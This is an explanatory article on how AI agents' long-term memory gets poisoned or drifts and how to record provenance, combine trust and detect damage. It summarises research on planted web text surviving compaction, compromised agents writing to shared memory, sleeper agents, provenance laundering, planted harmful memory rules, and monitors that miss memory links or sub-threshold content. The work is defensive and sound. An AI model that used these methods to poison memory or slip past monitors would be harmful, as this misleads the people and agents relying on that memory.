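# Three routes to agent memory corruption, and how to prevent, detect and repair each

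## What agent memory is and how the three routes differ

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task by calling tools, reading the results and choosing the next step. The tools may search the web, open email, read files or query a database, and what they return is called a tool response. Many agents also keep notes from one task to the next, which serve as their memory. A coding assistant may record a repository's conventions, a customer-service agent may track a case over several weeks, and several agents in one company may share a set of notes. Agent memory corruption occurs when these notes come to state or imply something false. Memory poisoning is deliberate corruption, in which someone gets false or malicious content into the memory.

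An agent that keeps notes between tasks needs different safety checks from one that does not. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the older arrangement, in which an agent resets after every task and a designer need only check that the current prompt is clean and that the agent has permission for its current tool calls. Once the agent has a memory, harmful text may have arrived months earlier, and filtering today's prompt does not remove it. The survey covers 435 works, which concentrate on how agents accumulate and retrieve stored state and give less attention to governing, repairing or discarding it.

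### Context window, retrieval and compaction

A language model works only on the text in its context window, which has a maximum length. The window holds the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the user's request, tool responses and any notes the agent has recalled. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) classify this text as short-term memory because it disappears with the session. Long-term memory is text or records that an agent stores in one session and can read in later ones. They divide it into three kinds. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the world, experience memory holds past actions and their results, and procedural memory holds sequences of steps that the agent loads and follows for matching tasks. They rate procedural memory as the higher-impact target because it directly governs what the agent does.

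Retrieval brings stored entries back into the context window, and agents differ in how freely they retrieve them. HERMES, an agent from Nous Research, copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so an entry is present whether or not the task calls for it. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, reads its memory only when the model decides to call a search tool. Dash and colleagues tested both agents and found that poisoned entries influenced later sessions far more often on HERMES. They give the difference in retrieval as one reason.

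An agent that searches its memory often ranks entries by how close they are in meaning to the query. A vector database supports this by storing each passage as a list of numbers, with similar passages near each other. Kaharova and Komenda (2026) point out in *Trust No History*, a security conference talk, that the database returns the passages nearest to the query whether or not they are true.

Compaction replaces a long interaction history with a shorter summary, often when the context window fills. Some agents save this summary to long-term memory. The model keeps what looks important and drops the rest, which can include where a statement came from. According to Dash and colleagues, compaction prompts typically do not require the model to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones. A summary can therefore list a claim from an unknown website next to a decision by the user without identifying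 the source of either.

### A store, a write function and a read function

Dash and colleagues represent a memory system as a triple, *M* = (*S*, *W*, *R*). *S* is the store. *W* is the write function, which turns the agent's current context into an update of the store. *R* is the read function, which takes a query and returns a subset of the stored entries. Nothing in the triple checks whether an entry is true or where it came from. Likewise, the agents they describe typically store whatever the model decides to store, without validating it first.

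The notation separates three things that are easy to confuse. Write success is whether bad content gets into *S*. Once it is there, the retrieval rate is the share of the queries that matter for which *R* returns it. The effect on behaviour needs its own measure because an agent may still ignore a bad entry it has retrieved. For example, a poisoned note about a supplier the company never deals with again is written successfully, but it is not retrieved and does not affect behaviour.

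On the writing side, the same authors distinguish four channels, according to what sets off the write and what settles its content:

1. **Explicit instruction.** Something in the context tells the agent to remember a given statement, and the agent stores it as told. The instruction ought to come from the user. It can also come from a document that the agent was only supposed to read.
2. **Standing write policy.** The system prompt tells the agent to save relevant or important information. Any incoming text can then lead to a write, and the model judges what qualifies.
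3. **Compaction.** The context window reaches its limit, or the session ends, and the agent condenses the history into a lasting summary. The compaction prompt and the model's own summarising settle what survives.
4. **Turning experience into a procedure.** The agent finishes a task, notices that it has found a new workflow or recovered from an error, and saves the steps as a reusable skill. HERMES does this; OpenClaw does not.

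A write's channel depends on what triggered it. If a user asks the agent to turn its last task into a skill, the write belongs to the first channel, even though the result is a procedure.

Dash and colleagues call the first channel a "direct write", meaning only that an explicit instruction dictates the content, and call the other three "inferred writes". From here on, a direct write means an entry that another agent with write access puts into the store. The agent that later reads the entry has no part in composing it. The Dash study does not cover this case, because it assumes an outside attacker who can plant text in web pages, emails and files but cannot access the memory directly, and it excludes stores that several users share. Its findings therefore apply to agents that take in hostile text, and provide little evidence about harmful entries written by another agent with write access.

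### One false belief, three ways in

Suppose a company has three agents that share one memory. A research agent gathers information about suppliers, a records agent logs deliveries, and a buying agent reads what the other two have stored and places orders. The research and records agents are upstream agents to the buying agent because it relies on their output. One day the buying agent stops ordering from Supplier A, a sound firm with good prices, because the shared memory now contains the belief "Supplier A is unreliable".

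The belief may have arrived by direct write. An attacker takes control of the research agent, for instance by stealing its credentials, and uses it to store a note that Supplier A misses its deadlines. The buying agent retrieves the note as it would any other. The attack doesn't require a deceptive web page or email, and the shared store works as designed.

In another case, the research agent works correctly but reads false information. It opens a rival supplier's web page, where someone has placed a false account of Supplier A's performance. The page is one of dozens of tool responses in a long session. When the session ends, the agent summarizes its history for the shared memory. The summary includes the false account but omits that a competitor published it.

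This second case resembles prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material that an agent will read so that the model follows it as an instruction. Prompt injection works only while the planted text is in the context window, whereas one successful write to memory is enough to reach later sessions, as Dash and colleagues stress. The web page also doesn't have to contain an instruction, because a false statement that looks worth remembering can enter memory through the standing write policy or through compaction.

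The third route is gradual drift, in which stored beliefs slowly depart from the facts through skewed data, selective retention or repeated rewriting, with or without an attacker. It can happen even when every stored record is correct. Suppose that Supplier A has made a hundred deliveries, five of them late. The records agent's policy is to save notable events, and a late delivery is more notable than a punctual one, so it keeps all five late deliveries and only five of the other ninety-five. The buying agent then infers from the records that Supplier A is late half the time, or the next round of compaction writes that rate into the store, when the true rate is 5%.

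In the direct write, an attacker controls one agent's write function. In the web page case, the agent applies its own write function to hostile input. In the delivery records case, each write is defensible, but *S* as a whole is a faulty sample of the world.

| | Direct write | Summarised tool response | Gradual drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who composes the entry | The compromised research agent | The uncompromised research agent, from an outsider's text | The records agent, one record at a time; a later summary or the reader draws the conclusion |
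| Is an attacker necessary? | Yes, with control of an upstream agent | For poisoning, yes: someone who can place text where a tool will fetch it | No, though an attacker can skew the data on purpose |
| Is any single entry false? | Usually | Usually, even when it summarises the page accurately | Not necessarily |
| When harm appears | At the first relevant retrieval | At the first relevant retrieval after the summary | Over weeks or months, with no clear beginning |

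Some cells of the table are less firm than they look, because memory can be corrupted without an attacker. A research agent that nobody has attacked can invent the claim about Supplier A and store it, and the entry will look the same as a planted one. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of software security risks, calls this cascading hallucination in its guide to threats against agents. An agent produces something inaccurate, memory and other agents reinforce it, and the error spreads through later decisions. In OWASP's example, an agent mistakes an anomalous financial transaction for a legitimate one, and other agents then validate the mistake and act on it. An honest but mistaken web page can likewise have the same effect as a hostile one. The buying agent places the same bad order whether or not there was an attacker, but the difference matters for prevention and for the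 investigation afterwards.

How soon a corrupted memory causes harm also depends more on when the agent retrieves it than on the write itself. A direct write about Supplier A has no effect until someone needs what Supplier A sells, which may be a day or several months later.

The buying agent cannot easily tell the direct write from the summarised web page, because both reach it as a note from the research agent, in the research agent's usual style. To separate them, an investigator has to know what the research agent had read when it wrote the note. That requires provenance, the record of who or what an entry came from and which earlier entries it was derived from. The delivery records, by contrast, may have perfect provenance, and a reviewer who checks them one at a time against the delivery slips will pass every one.

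### True once, or true somewhere else

A memory can be wrong without being corrupted. Suppose a strike closed Supplier A's plant in March, the research agent noted the delays, and the plant has run normally since June. A buying agent that avoids Supplier A in October because of the March note is relying on information that was true but is now stale. Ding and colleagues list stale memory, which overrides fresh observation because nothing marks it as expired, separately from poisoned memory. They also list lossy consolidation, in which a summary drops a date or identifier that a later action needs.

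The practical test is whether the entry, or the overall picture, was right when the agent stored it. If it was, a newer observation or an expiry date will fix the problem, and other entries from the same source are still as trustworthy as before. If it was wrong from the start, those other entries are suspect too. The distinction can become less clear over time, because a store that keeps the March delays but never records the punctual months that followed will drift, even though its only problem at first was an outdated note.

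Scope causes a similar confusion. *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark that follows poisoned memories from storage to consequences and repair, has a category for statements that were correct within their original scope but that the agent applied outside it. Suppose the records agent stores the finding that Supplier A is late with refrigerated goods. If a later summary drops the word "refrigerated", repeated rewriting has made the stored memory false. If the word is still there but the buying agent ignores it when ordering steel, the memory is correct and the agent has misused it, so cleaning the store would not help.

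The same benchmark treats failures of authority separately from factual errors. An agent fails in this way when it lets a weaker source override a stronger one, whether or not the weaker source is right. For example, a buying agent would fail if it gave a rival's web page precedence over the company's own records, even if the late deliveries reported on the page were real. A defender who looks only for false statements will miss this kind of failure.

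### Other maps of the same ground

Anyone who reads further will meet these problems under other headings, and the headings do not line up.

The most widely cited scheme in the practitioner material is OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications (2025), whose sixth category, ASI06, is Memory and Context Poisoning. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a co-lead of the category describes the core problem as persistence, meaning that attacker-controlled content enters memory or context and the system keeps trusting it. The co-lead's example is MemoryTrap, a flaw that Cisco researchers found in the coding agent Claude Code. A developer cloned a repository, let the agent help and approved the installation of a dependency. Malicious content then reached the agent's persistent memory and global configuration, where it could influence behaviour in other projects and after a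 reboot. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, closed the specific path Cisco had reported by removing user memories from the system prompt.

ASI06 is broad. *OWASP ASI06*, a summary of the category by the security vendor PointGuard AI, includes crafted content that an agent summarises into memory, repeated small taints that shift stored knowledge over time, and contamination that passes between cooperating agents. On that reading, ASI06 covers all three routes to the Supplier A belief, at least when an attacker is involved. But OWASP puts insecure communication between agents in a separate category, ASI07, and its threat guide also has entries for agent communication poisoning and rogue agents. A compromised research agent that writes to shared memory falls under several of these, so a team that assigns OWASP's categories to different people should decide beforehand who owns that case.

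*SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026), which presents a memory system for several agents on one machine, also describes three attack vectors. The first two match the first two routes here. In "direct injection", a malicious agent writes false information to shared memory, and in "indirect injection", an agent processes malicious external data and stores the result as trusted. The third, "gradual erosion", differs from the third route here. It refers to a sleeper agent that behaves well for a long period to build up trust, then begins to inject poisoned memories. For Supplier A, that would be a research agent that files accurate notes all year and a planted one in December. The planted note would still be false information written directly to memory, as in direct injection.

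The difference affects detection. Bhardwaj looks for the sleeper by statistically analysing each agent's past behaviour, and scores the agent's trustworthiness accordingly. This analysis would find little in the records agent from the delivery example, because that agent applies the same retention policy on the last day as on the first. A product that claims to cover "gradual" memory attacks may have been built only for sleepers, so a buyer should ask which of the two its maker has tested.

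"Drift" is the least settled of these terms. Kaharova and Komenda divide memory corruption into five types: poisoned retrieval, poisoned summaries, incremental drift, dormant entries that wait for a trigger, and spread from agent to agent. They insist that drift is something an attacker does, one harmless-looking turn at a time. In the GitHub discussion of *Update ASI06_Memory_and_Context_Poisoning .md*, a reviewer of a draft of ASI06 instead proposed an entry for "cognitive drift", a slow and unintended divergence from the real world with no clear attacker. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey, uses "context drift" to mean the gradual departure of an agent's working context from its assigned task, which can happen without any false belief in long-term memory. The definition of gradual drift should not require an attacker because, as the delivery records show, a rival or a retention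 policy can produce the same skewed store.

MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, makes another distinction, between poisoning of memory and poisoning of a thread (the earlier messages of a conversation that are still in the model's context). Knowing which of these holds the bad content helps a responder decide what to clean, but it does not show how the content got there.

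Ordinary user queries are a further route. Vectorize's *OWASP ASI06* lists MINJA among the known attacks, a method from Dong and colleagues (2025) that injects memories through queries alone. Routes can also combine. For example, a rival's web page could corrupt the research agent's private notes, and the research agent could then write its conclusion about Supplier A into the memory that the buying agent reads.

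## Recording where each memory came from

A system has to record where each entry came from when an agent writes it, because nobody can reliably reconstruct the source later. Protecting the memory therefore starts before any attack, with a list of everything that can write to it.

### An inventory of writers

For each process that can write, the list states what the process reads, whose authority its writes carry and who reads the result. For the company with three agents it might look like this:

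| Process that writes | What it reads | Whose authority it carries | Who reads the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent saving a note | Web pages, supplier emails, shared memory | Purchasing department's account | Buying agent, later research sessions |
| Compaction at the end of a research session | Everything in the research agent's context window | Purchasing department's account | Buying agent, later research sessions |
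| Records agent logging a delivery | Delivery slips, the carrier's tracking feed | Warehouse account | Buying agent |
| Employee correcting an entry | Anything | The named employee | All three agents |

The rows are processes because one agent can contain several writers. Compaction is easy to leave out, although it reads the most, including pages that the research agent opened and decided to ignore. The dangerous rows are those in which a process reads text that anyone can publish and writes under the company's own account. (Whether each agent should have that write access at all is a question of permissions, which a later section takes up.)

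### What each entry needs

| Field | What to record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | The authenticated agent or person, and the process | Finding everything else that a compromised account wrote |
| Source | The channel and the exact page, email or slip | Comparing the entry with what the agent read |
| Time | When the writer stored it, and when the event happened | Limiting a search to the period of an attack; expiring old entries |
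| Parent entries | The memories that the writer had in view | Following a false claim into the summaries built on it |
| Trust at writing | The level that policy gave the source at that moment | Explaining why the system accepted the entry; rating it again if the source loses its standing |
| Later edits | Who changed the entry, when, and the earlier text | Separating an entry that was false from the start from one that somebody altered |

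The software around the model should fill in these fields, because a model that has just read hostile text may record whatever source the text suggests. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) describes a memory system called Aegis that sets each memory's trust level based on the channel it came through. Aegis treats what the user types as internal, and tool output, web content and writes from other agents as untrusted. A caller may declare a lower trust level than its own but never a higher one.

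Someone who can alter an entry may also be able to alter its history. A hash chain guards against this by storing in each log record a short fingerprint of the one before it, so an altered record no longer matches the fingerprint in the next. Few systems seem to have such protection. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, found little reporting of tamper-evident records.

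### Why summaries lose their sources

A process that stores one note at a time can attach a source to each, but compaction makes this harder. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) points out that the summariser has to process the whole window and flattens it into one text, so compaction inherently loses provenance. *KVMem* (2026) writes the compaction step as *C* and shows that two different histories can produce the same summary, *C*(*H*₁) = *C*(*H*₂). Suppose the warehouse manager reports late deliveries in one session, and in another the only report is the rival's page. If both sessions are summarised as "Supplier A misses deadlines", a reader cannot tell from the summary which session it came from.

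Summaries also gain details that were not in any source. Translation is one cause. An English message may mention a brother without saying whether he is older or younger, but a summary in a language with separate words for the two has to use one or the other. *Provenance Loss and Repair in Multilingual Compaction* (2026) shows that the resulting note can be identical to one made from a message that did say which he was.

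A more common cause is that the summariser adds plans of its own. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that 21 include a request for decisions or next steps. They then used an automated judge to sort 26,881 summary entries, written with OpenClaw's compaction prompt, by whether a tool output or the previous summary supported them. The judge found no support for 67.7% of the open to-do items, compared with 3.4% of the entries recording exact identifiers. It leaned towards "unsupported", so these shares are upper limits. Agents act on these additions. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the failing action carried out a specific summary entry, and no tool output supported 22 of those 29 entries.

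It is therefore safest to record sources during compaction, while the full history is still available. Listing everything in the context window as a parent of the summary is simple and misses nothing, but one bad page then makes the whole summary suspect. Splitting the summary into statements, each with its own parents, avoids this problem. However, a person or program must then judge which sources each statement came from, and will sometimes be wrong.

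### Inheriting restrictions and combining trust

Suppose the research agent writes a summary from a confidential price quote, the company's delivery log and a rival's web page. If every agent can read the summary, the quote has leaked. If the summary counts as company knowledge, the rival's claims gain the same authority as the company's own records. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) states a rule that prevents the second problem: consolidation may preserve information but must not upgrade the authority of its source.

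Only teams that may read every source of a summary may read the summary. If purchasing and finance may read the quote, and purchasing and the warehouse may read the log, only purchasing may read a summary of both. When a team loses access to the quote, it must also lose access to every summary that draws on the quote.

Trust is harder to combine because it comes in degrees. If the delivery log has a trust value of 1.0, a trade journal 0.9 and the rival's page 0.2, the combined value could be 0.7 (the average), 0.2 (the minimum) or 0.18 (the product).

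An average of 0.7 makes the summary look fairly reliable, even though one of its sources is the rival's page, which scores 0.2. Padding the summary with three more documents that score 1.0 raises the average to 0.85 but leaves the rival's claim unchanged. The minimum stays at 0.2 however many good sources are added. But it is the same for one weak source as for five, and one poorly sourced statement gives a whole summary of twenty a low score.

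Multiplying the sources' scores lowers the result with each additional weak source, but also with each reliable one. Ten sources at 0.9 give 0.35, even if all ten independently report the same thing, which should raise confidence. Multiplying suits a claim that fails if any one of its sources is wrong, such as a total added up from several invoices.

The minimum is the better default for deciding what an entry may be used for, because an attacker cannot dilute it. The system should still store the separate values so a defender can apply another rule later. None of the three results is the probability that the summary is true.

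### MAP-Graph

*MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) combines a minimum with a product in a memory layer between a group of agents and the actions they propose. The layer records each task as a graph with eight types of node, including agents, tools, resources, memories and actions, and ten types of edge, such as "derived from", "summarised from", "read by" and "used for action". When an agent writes a memory, the software attaches the identifiers of the memories the agent had retrieved and the sources it could see. Only those with the right to read all of these memories and sources can read the new memory.

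When an agent queries the memory, MAP-Graph removes every record that the agent may not read, before any ranking. A forbidden record therefore cannot win a place by being highly relevant. MAP-Graph then multiplies each remaining record's similarity to the query by its path trust, and returns the top five. Path trust is a product, limited to the range from 0 to 1:

ρ = *S* · *I* · *F* · *P* · *V* · *A*

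*S* is the lowest trust value among the original sources. *I* is a penalty for bad ancestry. It is 0.25 if any ancestor is untrusted or poisoned, 0.45 if any is private and 0.15 if any is revoked, and these values are multiplied together if several apply. *F* falls each time the record is rewritten, and a summary lowers it by 0.10. *P* is 1 if the agent may read the record and 0 if not. *V* adds 5% for each high-trust ancestor, up to 20%. *A* is the writer's reliability, normally 0.95.

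For the summary of the log, the journal and the rival's page, this gives 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.90 × 1 × 1.10 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05. Without the rival's page, it gives at most 0.846.

The last step comes when an agent proposes an action. MAP-Graph blocks a high-risk action if any supporting memory has an untrusted, private or revoked ancestor. Otherwise it may block the action, remove material, ask for a new check or refer the matter to the user, depending on the risk and the fault. The most trusted supporting memory must also reach a threshold: 0.30 for an answer, 0.60 for an ordinary action and 0.85 for a high-risk one. The clean summary about Supplier A, at 0.846, would fall just short of the high-risk threshold. Wang and colleagues set these constants by hand, and anyone who adopts the design will probably need to tune them.

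The tests of MAP-Graph used 2,700 synthetic tasks in corporate work, software engineering and research assistance, with the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Four agents took turns in each task, and the final action was simulated. The comparison system with "flat" provenance had the same information on each record but did not follow parent entries. All figures are percentages.

| | Task success | Exact decision | Unsafe actions | Poisoned tasks wrongly allowed | Forbidden reads that succeeded |
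|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MAP-Graph | 94.96 | 72.70 | 1.52 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat provenance | 74.67 | 46.41 | 20.81 | 36.44 | 43.08 |
| No action gate | 69.44 | 42.63 | 27.00 | 34.89 | 0 |
| No trust propagation | 87.37 | 56.44 | 8.56 | 0 | 0 |
| No permission filter | 96.00 | 78.63 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 100 |

The flat system's result is the best argument for the parent-entries field, because more than a third of the poisoned tasks got through when labels covered only single records. In the last row, the agents did better on almost every measure without the permission filter, so a team that tracked only task success would have removed it, even though every observed attempt to read a forbidden record then succeeded.

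The benchmark labels its sources as untrusted, private or revoked, so the zeros show that MAP-Graph carries a known warning through later summaries, not that it can discover a poisoned source nobody has labelled. Task success is higher than the rate of exact decisions because it also counts any safe refusal as a success when the right decision was something other than "allow". On the tasks about risky actions, MAP-Graph wrongly allowed 41 of 450. Each method had only one run. The system also cleared its memory after every task, so the results don't cover a store that grows over months.

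### Origin-bound authority

Louck (2026) argues in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* that a defence that tracks what each memory was derived from can still fail if an attacker can make the hostile source drop out of the record. Louck calls this laundering and describes three forms. The agent may paraphrase hostile text into its own note, a trusted tool may return text that an attacker supplied, or an attacker may plant several copies of a claim that look like independent agreement.

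Louck's design bases an item's authority on the channel through which it entered the system. A monitor outside the model labels every write as coming from the user, a trusted tool, the agent itself or an untrusted external source. Content from users and trusted tools may drive actions, and the agent's own notes may inform them. Untrusted content and anything derived from it have no authority to act. If untrusted text goes into a call to a trusted tool, the tool's output is also untrusted.

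Before a consequential action such as a payment, the monitor checks whether any untrusted memory pushed the agent towards the value that matters, such as the payee. If so, the action goes ahead only if two independent trusted parties confirm the value, or if the user authorises that exact action with a single-use token. An internal supplier register and a bank's confirmation would count as two parties, but two copies of a web page would count as none.

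The proof covers a small model of this design. Louck wrote the model in TLA+, a language for specifying systems as states and transitions, and used a program to enumerate all 3,270 states the model could reach with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement of two confirmations. No item of untrusted origin authorised a consequential action in any of these states without the two confirmations or a fresh authorisation from the user. The program also showed that the guarantee fails if the monitor does not label origins when memories are written, or if the gate relies on content or on a derivation link that paraphrasing can erase.

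Louck then checked every state that satisfies the safety conditions, including those the model never reaches, and found that no single step from any of them leads to an unsafe state. This supports extending the result to stores of any size, but the argument that size makes no difference was made by hand, and there is no complete machine-checked proof yet.

The guarantee depends on the labels being right. Louck assumes that the monitor can authenticate each channel, that the attacker cannot forge a label or take over the user's means of authorisation, and that the confirming parties are independent. Memory shared between agents is out of scope, so the result gives no assurance against a compromised research agent writing under its own valid credentials. The guarantee also does not cover answers, which may still repeat a false memory.

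Another possible gap is that a monitor looking for memories that favour the chosen payee might miss the Supplier A case, because the rival's page names no payee and only discourages the buying agent from using one supplier.

In Louck's own benchmark, which used eight models, laundering attacks succeeded against undefended agents 68% of the time. None of 192 attempts against the new design succeeded in any of the three forms, which puts the true success rate below about 2% for those scenarios. The design also approved every legitimate action that had two confirmations. In a separate test with three models, an attacker who controlled two independent confirming parties succeeded 67% of the time.

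The criticism applies only partly to MAP-Graph, which Louck did not test. MAP-Graph's software records parents when an agent writes, so a paraphrase should not remove them. A trusted tool that repeats an attacker's text is a more serious problem for any lineage-based scheme. Even a strict version of Louck's lineage baseline, which refused whenever provenance was unclear, let through 74% of those attacks. The remedy is to record the inputs of every tool call as parents of its output.

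### Errors planted before a reset

A link to a source is useful only if someone can still open the source. In *Don't Lose the Thread* (October 2026), Zhu, Liang and colleagues tested what happens when an agent can't open it. They built an agent that writes its plan and verified facts into a working memory. When its context becomes cluttered, the agent can clear the conversation and continue from those notes alone. They took runs that had otherwise succeeded on GAIA, a set of research questions for agents, and edited the notes by hand at different points.

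When the agent's plan was changed just after the agent had written it, the agent followed the false plan to the end, having gathered no evidence that could contradict it. The agent often noticed when a fact was changed mid-task, because the search results behind the fact were still in the conversation. It never recovered when the changed fact was one it had stored before a reset.

Zhu and colleagues' study is qualitative and gives no detection rates, and the memory they edited lasted for one task, not across sessions. But the explanation should also hold for long-term memory, since a later session also begins without the original evidence.

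The raw source should be kept for as long as any memory derived from it remains in use, and each memory entry should store a pointer to its source. Zhu and colleagues propose such pointers but have not built them. The source should be a saved copy of what the agent read, because a web page can change after the visit. The copy can be kept on disk, where it takes up no room in the context window. Keeping it in the window would defeat the purpose of compaction, as *Provenance Loss and Repair in Multilingual Compaction* notes. Rereading a hostile page exposes the reader to it again, so a process with no tools and no write access should check memories against their sources. The copies and pointers also help to trace and repair damage later.

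### Origin is not truth

A complete record shows where a statement came from, but not whether it is correct. Min and Chen found that summary entries with a source were correct 92.2% of the time and entries without one 90.6%, so having a source made almost no difference to accuracy. In their survey of agent traces, Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish influence from support, because a false memory can cause an action without providing evidence for it. A "used for action" link records only that the memory influenced the action.

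A system that treats a memory's origin as a substitute for its truth can reject correct memories. Aegis ranks memories by a weighted sum of similarity and trust. Karunanidhi planted false memories through an untrusted channel and found that the default trust weight of 0.15 made no measurable difference. Raising the weight to 0.35 lifted accuracy from 0.317 to 0.475. Karunanidhi then removed the false memories and marked the genuine evidence as untrusted. With the higher weight, accuracy fell to 0.042 because the ranking excluded the correct memory for all 120 questions.

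MAP-Graph multiplies similarity by trust, whereas Aegis adds them, but it penalizes a true statement from a poor source at least as heavily. A record with a path trust of 0.05 needs seventeen times the similarity of a clean record at 0.85 to rank equally. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of retrieved entries that may come from untrusted sources, which would still allow some of them through, but has not tested the idea.

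None of these methods can detect skewed but authentic data. The records agent's ten delivery notes all come from genuine slips with a trust value of 1.0, so the average, the minimum and the product are also 1.0. MAP-Graph would find no bad ancestor, and Louck's monitor would find only trusted origins. The agent never stored the ninety punctual deliveries, so a graph of stored entries has no node for them. A defender needs a count of deliveries from outside the memory to notice that they are missing.

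## When a compromised upstream agent writes to shared memory

In the direct write against Supplier A, an attacker uses the research agent's stolen credentials to store a note saying that the supplier misses its deadlines. The provenance record correctly names the research agent's account as the writer, so it doesn't reveal the attack.

The attacker doesn't need to do anything more. When someone asks the buying agent for steel, perhaps three weeks later, the agent retrieves the note, weighs it along with the prices and orders elsewhere. By then the company may have replaced the stolen credentials, but the note is still in shared memory. The buying agent has never dealt with the attacker, so an investigator who sees only the bad order may blame the buying agent's model.

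A company can't simply block writes to shared memory. *SMSR* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents with persistent memory, points out that the writes that make memory useful also give attackers access. Retrieved memories act as examples for the model to follow, so a false account of past experience can steer an agent even if it contains no instructions. When many users share a memory store, what one user gets into it can affect everyone who uses it later.

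Researchers have tested this route less than attacks on single agents. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies and examined 22 closely that had released code, data or other materials. Most of the evidence came from agents working alone, and less of it covered persistent threats and complex groups of agents.

### Communication links and memory links

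Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MAPLE-Guard*, distinguish two ways in which one agent can influence another. A communication link connects two agents that can send each other messages. A memory link arises when an agent or a store writes, retrieves, promotes, reuses or updates an entry. (To promote an entry is to move it from one agent's private memory into the shared memory.) They record each such event as

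*e* = (*u*, *v*, *m*, *a*, *t*)

where *u* is the source, *v* the target, *m* the entry, *a* the operation and *t* the time. The note about Supplier A produces two events. In one, the research agent writes the note to the shared store. In the other, three weeks later, the store supplies it to the buying agent. Neither event is a message between the two agents, who may have no communication link at all. A monitor that reads every message would find nothing, and cutting the research agent off from the others would leave the note where it is.

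Xiong and colleagues tested how far this weakens existing defences. They ran groups of eight agents for three rounds, with an attacker controlling three agents in each group. The attacker could store false experience through ordinary work or put entries directly into any store it could reach, but could not edit other agents' private memories. They measured harm by counting the final outputs for which an honest agent retrieved poisoned memory and then failed the task.

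Xiong and colleagues adapted six guards that watch messages or agents' behaviour. On AppWorld, where agents choose actions in simulated apps, the model gemma-4-31B produced 68.8% damaged outputs with no defence. With five of the guards the figure was between 68.9% and 73.9%, and with the other it fell to 56.4%. But when Qwen3.5-122B answered exam questions from MMLU, the same guards cut damaged outputs from 51.4% to between 5.6% and 11.0%. Watching messages can help, perhaps because an agent misled by its memory often repeats the error to others. They caution that the tests differ in too many ways to show that the unguarded memory links caused the failures.

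### What stored content does to later behaviour

*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens after bad content has reached the store. Its benchmark includes 104 tasks that begin with a harmful rule already in the agent's memory. The user makes an ordinary request containing a phrase that the rule ties to an unsafe operation, such as exposing a security key. The agents ran in OpenClaw with working tools inside isolated containers. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the full record of each run and scored whether harm had occurred.

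The share of unsafe outcomes ranged from 3.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 67.3% for GLM-4.7-Flash, and ten of the twelve models exceeded 35%. The average was 42%, compared with 9% when the harmful instruction was in a web page, email or other outside content. Li and colleagues suggest that many agents treat their own memory as trustworthy and examine it less than fresh input. The user may not notice anything wrong, because a compromised agent can still do the legitimate part of the task. GPT-5.4 completed that part in 77.9% of cases, although 38.5% of its runs ended unsafely.

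The ranking has several limitations. The judge was also the best-scoring model, and Li and colleagues chose it after a small internal trial. The rates for GLM-5, MiniMax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro do not match any whole number of tasks out of 104, so those models were probably tested on fewer. The planted rules also call for plainly dangerous operations, which a careful model can recognise. A model that resists those rules might still accept a planted claim such as "Supplier A is unreliable", which does not call for a dangerous operation.

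Li and colleagues found that three open-source security add-ons made little difference when tested on five models against several kinds of attack, including poisoned memory. Two raised the overall security score by roughly 2 to 8 points out of 100 for most models, and the third had almost no effect. The software around the model could matter more. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, scored 59.0 in OpenClaw and 43.8 in HERMES. A team should therefore test the combination of model and software it intends to run.

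The planted rules in AgentCanary keep their wording, but agents often change the content of a shared memory as they summarise it. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, tracked hostile messages through such summaries. They simulated 200 pairs of Reddit-style discussions between agents. In each pair, the first agent to reply was hostile in one discussion and constructive in the other, while the later agents had neutral instructions in both. Each later agent saw the message it was answering and a running summary of the discussion. The Detoxify classifier scored every message and summary for toxicity from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the alarm level.

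Every stored summary scored below 0.5, so a monitor using that level would have passed them all. But later messages averaged 0.141 after a hostile start and 0.001 after a constructive one. Wang and colleagues call the difference the sub-threshold propagation gap:

gap = E[toxicity of next message | summary below 0.5, hostile start] − E[toxicity of next message | summary below 0.5, neutral start]

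Here E stands for the average. The gap was 0.140 in the main test and 0.097 when the later agents saw only the summary, which left out the insults but still gave the sense of a quarrel. The summary alone could therefore pass on the influence.

Cleaning the finished summary left a gap of 0.086. Removing the hostile messages before the summariser read them reduced the gap to 0.0004. The order matters because the classifier can detect an insult but not the milder description that replaces it in the summary.

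The size of this effect is uncertain. The figures above come from gpt-4o-mini, and with Llama-3.1-8B the gap was only 0.015 before any defence. Wang and colleagues also measured hostility with a single classifier and did not test false beliefs. A false note about deliveries contains no hostile wording even before anyone summarises it, so the early cleaning that worked here would miss it unless it also checked whether the note was true.

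### Signals that expose the route

Bhardwaj names two signals of a malicious agent writing to shared memory: an abnormal volume of writes and content that contradicts established facts. A third signal is entries outside the agent's role. If the research agent normally stores ten notes a day and then stores three hundred, or if it records new bank details for a supplier, someone should check the entries. The note about Supplier A would contradict the warehouse's delivery slips, which show 95 of 100 deliveries on time.

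A new entry that conflicts with existing memory may still be true. If a strike closes Supplier A's plant, the first agent to report it will contradict a long record of punctual deliveries. The system should compare the entry with its source, because rejecting every contradiction would preserve outdated entries.

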